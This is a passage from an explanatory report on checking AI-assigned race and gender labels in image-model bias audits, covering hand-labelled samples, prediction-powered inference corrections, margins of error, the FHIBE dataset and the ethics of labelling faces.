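| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5% | 58.5% | 79.0% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B check the reasoning of Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family. GPT-4o's checks gave better results than Qwen2.5-72B's on every type of cue except the user's opinion. However, the Qwen pair started from a weaker model's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using two models from the same family.

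The table is less encouraging about changing family in general, since the second model improved on Qwen alone in only 7 of the 20 combinations. Kimi was the most accurate of these models on majority-opinion cues when answering alone, at 87.5%, but using it as the checker more than halved Qwen's accuracy. Each percentage is based on 200 questions and has no confidence interval, but differences that large are not due to chance.

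These results don't directly contradict those of Hossain and colleagues, who had each judge answer separately and measured whether their errors coincided. Wang and colleagues instead measured whether one model could correct another after reading its reasoning. In both studies, the fact that the second model came from a different developer was a poor guide to whether it would share the first model's errors or be able to correct them.

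### Direct tests on race and gender labels

All these experiments with judges concern facts, preferences and grades, not race or gender labels. There is less direct evidence on demographic labels, and it is mixed. The name-based tool pyethnicity was much less accurate on the voters whom Claude Haiku had left unlabelled, so many of the same names were difficult for both tools. But when DeepFace mislabelled the faces of unhappy women that Doh and colleagues generated, FairFace was usually right.

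*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing whether a labeller and an audited model fail on the same people. The study ran three gender classifiers and two face recognition systems on pictures of African-American and Caucasian women and men. People whose gender the classifier got wrong in some pictures and right in others were more likely to have a false non-match, in which the recognition system fails to see that two pictures show the same person. False matches, in which the system takes two different people for the same person, were less likely when one of the pictures had a gender error.

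An auditor who used such a classifier to compare recognition failures between women and men could therefore misjudge the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the classifier labels 50 of the women as men. The recognition system fails to match 8% of those 50 women, 2% of the other women and 1% of the men. The true failure rates are 2.3% for women and 1.0% for men, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. Using the classifier's labels, the auditor would measure rates of 2.0% and 1.3%, a gap about half the true size.

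## How to check the labels and correct the results

An auditor can find out how an AI labeller's errors affect a result by having people label a random sample of the same pictures. A few hundred hand labels are often enough to correct an overall count. They are much less useful when the audit compares many occupations or counts a rare group.

### Deciding what the hand labels should record

The auditor first has to state what the labels are meant to measure, because annotators can label perceived race or gender, but only self-reports can show how people identify. This step requires little besides time. Luna and colleagues propose a standard form for it called the THUMB card, where the auditor records where people will use the image model, what harm to expect there and which metric could detect it.

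If everyone's group is already on record, the auditor doesn't need a labeller. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that, in software evaluation, replacing exact observations with generated labels adds cost and random variation but no information.

### Drawing the sample

The hand-labelled pictures should be a random sample of the audited ones, because a labeller's accuracy can differ a lot between sets of pictures. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, came close to this in an audit of DALL-E 2 and an early Stable Diffusion. For prompts such as "doctor", they took 50 pictures of people and had three crowd workers, paid an average of $12 an hour, label the gender, race and age of each. They used the majority answer and dropped a picture if all three workers disagreed.

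For prompts that named a group, such as "a female doctor", they used FairFace instead. To justify this, they compared FairFace's labels with the crowd workers' labels on the first set of pictures. Across occupations, the two sets of labels gave gender shares with a correlation of at least 0.99 and shares of White people with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.89. This is reassuring about gender, but the comparison didn't include the prompts for which they relied on FairFace.

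A high correlation can also hide a large error. If Face++ were equally accurate for every occupation, its measured shares of women would have a correlation of 1 with the true shares, but it would still measure an even split as 39.5% women. The auditor should therefore report the average difference between the hand labels and the machine labels.

Rare groups need a different kind of sample, because if a group makes up 1% of the people in the generated pictures, 500 random pictures will contain only about five of its members. Naik and Nushi could not calculate meaningful correlations for people under 18 or over 60, or for any race except Black and White, because the image models generated so few pictures of these groups.

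An auditor can hand-label a larger share of the pictures that the labeller assigned to the rare group than of the rest, then weight the results. Suppose the labeller assigns 300 of 10,000 pictures to the group. If the auditor hand-labels 100 of those and 400 of the other 9,700, each picture in the first batch stands for 3 and each in the second for about 24. This is a good way to find pictures wrongly assigned to the group, but a poor way to find members the labeller missed. If there were ten such members among the 9,700, the 400 would probably include none of them.

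### Accuracy by group and prompt type

The auditor can calculate coverage and accuracy for each group from the same sample. If 250 of the 500 people are women and the labeller gets 77% of them right, the margin of error for that accuracy figure is about 5 percentage points. If those women were split evenly among 20 occupations, each occupation would have only 12 or 13, and the margin would be about 23 points.

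It is better to choose a few broad types of prompt in advance, such as prompts that usually produce a visible face and prompts that often produce a helmet or mask. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method for correcting the scores that language models give to other models, and one version of the method has separate error rates for different kinds of output.

### Prediction-powered inference

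Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that needs no assumptions about how the labeller works. The auditor takes the average of the machine labels, then adds the average difference between human and machine labels on the hand-labelled sample. With $N$ machine-labelled pictures and $n$ hand-labelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

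where $\tilde{f}_i$ is the machine label of a picture without a hand label, and $y_j$ and $f_j$ are the human and machine labels of a picture in the sample. Each label is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man.

Suppose an image model draws equal numbers of women and men, and a labeller as accurate as Face++ labels 10,000 of its pictures. It labels 39.5% of them as women. People then label another 500 random pictures from the same model. On average, the sample would contain 57.4 women whom the labeller labelled as men and 4.7 men whom it labelled as women. The labeller therefore undercounts women by (57.4 − 4.7) / 500, or 10.5 percentage points. Adding this to 39.5% gives a corrected estimate of 50%.

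The 95% margin has to allow for chance in both sets of pictures:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.113}{500} + \frac{0.239}{10{,}000}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the human-minus-machine differences and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the machine labels. The 500 hand labels alone would give a margin of 4.4 points. An auditor who treated the machine labels as correct would report 39.5% with a margin of 1 point, even though that estimate is about ten points away from the truth.

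Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the hand labels. With a million machine labels the margin would still be 2.9 points, but with 2,000 hand labels and the original 10,000 machine labels it would fall to 1.8.

The same calculation can handle missing labels. The auditor enters 0 for every picture the labeller leaves unlabelled. If one of those pictures is in the hand-labelled sample and shows a woman, the difference of 1 between the hand label and the 0 goes into the correction. The hand labels thus also correct the result if the labeller leaves pictures of women unlabelled more often.

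The method can also correct gaps between groups of real people, if a random sample of them report their own race. Group B's approval rate is the share of all applicants who belong to B and got a loan, divided by the share who belong to B. The auditor can use the sample to correct both shares. In the earlier lending example, one labeller misplaced mostly the B members who had been approved, so B's approval rate came out as 55% (27.5% of all applicants divided by 50%). A large enough sample would let the auditor correct the 27.5% to 30%, which gives the true rate of 60% (30% divided by 50%).

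Unlike BIRDiE, this requires no assumption about surnames. But the auditor has to collect the self-reports, and the applicants who agree to answer may differ from the rest.

### When the labeller is poor

*PPI++* (2023) points out that the original correction can give wider intervals than the hand labels alone when the machine labels are inaccurate. It therefore multiplies the machine labels' contribution by a number $\lambda$, chosen from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the hand labels.

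The table compares the margins for four methods, in percentage points. The first method uses only 500 hand labels, and the other three also use 10,000 machine labels. Half the people are women.

| Method | Labeller as accurate as Face++ | Labeller right about 60% of women and 50% of men |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Inverting the error formula | 3.9 | 44 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | 5.9 |
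| The same, with $\lambda$ tuned | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The tuned version is the safest choice here, because the worst a bad labeller can do is fail to help.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless favour inverting the formula, because the hand-labelled set may have a different mix of groups from the audited pictures. Inversion still works then, as long as the labeller's accuracy on each group is the same in both sets, whereas prediction-powered inference can give wrong results. This is an advantage for an auditor who has to borrow hand labels from another study, but not when the hand labels are a random sample of the audited pictures.

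Lee and colleagues also provide a way to plan how many hand labels to collect. In one of their examples, the labeller is right about 90% of one group and 70% of the other, and it returns a share of 30%. About 200 hand labels are then enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected share is zero, so the interval can't extend below it. If the labeller had returned a share of 50%, their formula would require nearly 900 hand labels for an interval that narrow. They suggest starting with about ten hand labels per group, then collecting more from whichever group adds most to the uncertainty, which would be women for a labeller like Face++.

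All these intervals assume that the auditor chose the labeller before looking at the sample. An auditor who rewords the labelling prompt until the output matches the 500 hand labels will underestimate the labeller's errors on other pictures. The simplest solution is to tune the prompt on a separate set of hand labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) offers a method that needs fewer hand labels, because the auditor can use the same small sample to train a labeller and correct its results.

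### Comparing two audited models

To save money, an auditor might measure the labeller's accuracy on one image model's pictures and use it to correct the results for several models. Fiedler (2026) tested this kind of shortcut on language models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were right. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

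| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion, error rates from one shared set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate samples | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the results with one set of error rates for both models made a wrong result much worse. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's, so the same error rates could not fit both. Only prediction-powered inference put Gemma clearly ahead, and even its confidence interval narrowly missed the true value.

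On maths, the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between the two models, and the models were almost equally accurate. Yet applying the same correction to both put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model. A shared correction can therefore be wrong even when the judge passes a test for equal error rates.

An auditor who compares two image models should take a hand-labelled sample from each, which doubles the hand-labelling. Comparing two kinds of prompt, such as prompts for happy and unhappy people, also requires a separate sample for each.

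Fiedler recommends that reports of such comparisons state whether the results were corrected, and by what method. They should also give the number of hand labels, whether the models shared them, and which sources of random variation the interval covers. Finally, they should report the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers, with intervals, and how much its quality differs between the models. For a demographic audit, the equivalent is the labelling model's accuracy on each group, for each image model. If these figures are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

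### How many hand labels a labeller can save

The number of hand labels an auditor can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human and machine labels. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb that the number needed falls by a share of about $\rho^2$ when there are plenty of machine labels. For the labeller in the worked example, $\rho^2$ is 0.59. Suppose an auditor compares two image models that draw roughly equal numbers of women and men, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between them. The auditor would need about 1,570 hand labels per model without the labeller and about 640 with it.

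An AI labeller usually reduces the hand labels needed by much less when the group is rare. Suppose it correctly identifies 95% of a group's members and wrongly includes 2% of everyone else. If the group makes up half of the people sampled, the labeller reduces the hand labels needed by 87%. If the group makes up 1%, the reduction is only 30%, even though the labeller classifies 98% of people correctly.

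In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit that applies to every unbiased correction that uses a random hand-labelled sample. They consider a model whose answers are either right or wrong, and a judge that marks them. If the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, then $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. However many machine labels there are, they then help no more than doubling the number of hand labels would.

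Their theorem also applies to counts of women and men. The share of the larger group takes the place of the model's score, and the labeller's overall accuracy takes the place of the judge's agreement rate. If an image model draws 95% men, a labeller that answers "man" every time is right 95% of the time. An accuracy of 95% therefore doesn't show that a labeller can identify the women, and a labeller with that accuracy can save at most half of the hand labels. The limit doesn't apply to the worked example, where the labeller is 88% accurate and the larger group makes up only 50%.

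The limit rises as the labeller improves. If it makes only a fifth as many errors as there are women in the data, the hand labels could be worth up to ten times as many hand labels used alone. But in Dorner and colleagues' main tests, on exam questions and chatbot answers, they were worth less than twice as many, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The gain was somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of a simple right or wrong, so auditors should keep a labeller's probabilities if it provides them. Taking a separate hand-labelled sample for each kind of question rarely raised the gain above a factor of two.

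### Trying other labellers and thresholds

An auditor who already has hand labels can test a second AI labeller on the same sample, paying only that labeller's fees. The labellers' raw results may differ widely, but their corrected results should agree to within their margins of error. If they don't, the auditor should look for a mistake, such as a sample that wasn't random. The auditor should decide in advance which labeller will supply the main result, and report the other labellers' results alongside it.

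An auditor who changes the threshold or the labelling prompt, or upgrades the labelling model, also has to measure the model's errors again. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) studied language models that judged whether AI agents had done their tasks properly. Giving the strongest judge the policy document that the agents had to follow made it too strict and lowered its score on one measure from 0.736 to 0.580. The same document made no difference to a weaker judge.

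Companies can also change a hosted model without telling its users, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns. The auditor should record the model's version and the dates of labelling, and keep the pictures. Running the labeller on the hand-labelled sample again later is an easy way to find out whether it has changed.

Hand labels are still needed when several AI models label the data, because similar models may make the same errors and so add little to what one model provides. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find these shared errors.

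### The hand labels are measurements too

Every correction moves the result towards the hand labels, including their mistakes. If half the people are women, and the annotators mislabel 4% of the women as men but label all the men correctly, the corrected estimate of the share of women will be 48%. The margin of error won't account for the missing two percentage points. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that corrections of this kind assume the hand-labelled set is sound.

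Human labels depend on who the annotators are and how they are instructed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* observes that five experts can share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject, and advises against treating their combined labels as "ground truth". Naik and Nushi trained their crowd workers with 37 labelled examples from FairFace's own data. This probably made the workers more consistent, but it may also have taught them FairFace's conventions and so raised their agreement with the classifier they were checking.

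The auditor can keep the annotators' disagreements by averaging their answers, as *A Friendly Face* did, and using the averages as the hand labels. The corrected figure is then the average share of annotators who see a woman, which suits an audit of perceived gender. Dropping the disputed pictures, as Naik and Nushi did, limits the result to people most annotators could classify.

An auditor who needs a single label per picture can check whether disputed cases affect the conclusion by recalculating the results without them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators disagreed on 80 of 360 labels and settled them by discussion. Every main conclusion stayed the same when the comparison of judges was recalculated with only the other 280 labels.

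### FHIBE

Few collections of photographs have self-reported labels. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 collections that researchers have used to test for bias. Most consist of pictures scraped from the internet, and only four are described as having the consent of the people shown.

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) has more than 10,000 pictures of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and areas, all of whom consented, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. Xiang and colleagues explain in a supplement that participants reported their own ancestry by choosing one or more regions of the world, and could add subregions such as Eastern Africa. The annotations also cover skin tone, hair, lighting and camera position, according to Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork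 Sheet* (2025).

An auditor can use FHIBE to test how well a labeller matches what real people report about themselves, and whether it does worse in dim light or from certain camera positions. This is a good way to reject a weak labeller early. It can't replace a sample of the audited pictures, because FHIBE's photographs don't show how a labeller performs on generated faces or how viewers perceive those faces.

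FHIBE's ancestry regions also don't match the categories in most audits. Someone with South American ancestry might identify as White, Black, Hispanic or Indigenous, and a forced-choice test has no single correct answer for someone who chose both Africa and Europe. FHIBE can't give precise figures for small groups either, because it has about 25 people per country on average, and several pictures of one person are not independent tests.

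Such data will probably remain scarce. Nature Asia reports that the team found FHIBE challenging and expensive to create.

### Does hand-labelling defeat the purpose of automation?

Checking AI labels brings back some of the human work they were meant to replace, but not much if the audit needs only one overall figure. If three annotators each spend 30 seconds on a picture, labelling 500 pictures takes 12.5 hours and costs $150 at $12 an hour, before platform fees. The number of pictures needed hardly depends on the size of the audit, so a sample of 500 would serve for 10,000 pictures or for the 3.2 million that Girrbach and colleagues generated.

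The objection is stronger when an audit reports a separate result for every occupation. To correct the result for each of their 80 combinations of occupation and image model with a useful margin of error, Gupta and Brown would have had to hand-label most or all of their 8,000 pictures. That would have taken 200 hours, cost about $2,400 at the same rates, and left little need for DeepFace.

For a small audit, it may be better to have people label everything. An AI labeller is most useful in large or repeated audits, and for finding occupations that should have their own hand-labelled samples. If the auditor has only one overall hand-labelled sample, they should treat the uncorrected figures for single occupations as leads to follow up rather than as findings.

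### The ethical objection

To validate the labels, people have to judge strangers' race and gender by their looks, which many would consider wrong in other settings. Luna and colleagues warn that labelling the gender of generated faces can reinforce preconceived norms of gender expression, whether a classifier or a person assigns the label.

An auditor who uses FairFace without a human check still relies on people's judgements of strangers, because FairFace learned its categories from annotators who judged in the same way. Those judgements are older, and nobody has compared them with the new pictures. If the question is about clothing or skin colour, a measure that doesn't assign people to groups may make the judgement unnecessary. Otherwise, the auditor can limit the harm by asking annotators how most people would see the person, accepting "can't tell" as an answer and keeping a record of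 disagreements.

The objection is strongest when the pictures show real people who never agreed to take part. Sending their photographs to crowd workers exposes the images to strangers and risks misgendering the people in them. It is better to ask the people themselves where possible, and photographs of FHIBE's consenting participants can at least be used for a general test of the labeller.

Refusing to measure bias also has a downside. Sony AI describes an "ethics nihilism" in which developers decide not to check for bias at all because they lack responsible ways to do it. The company has an interest in promoting its own data set, but the problem is real, because a service that fails one group of users will go on failing them if nobody compares the groups.
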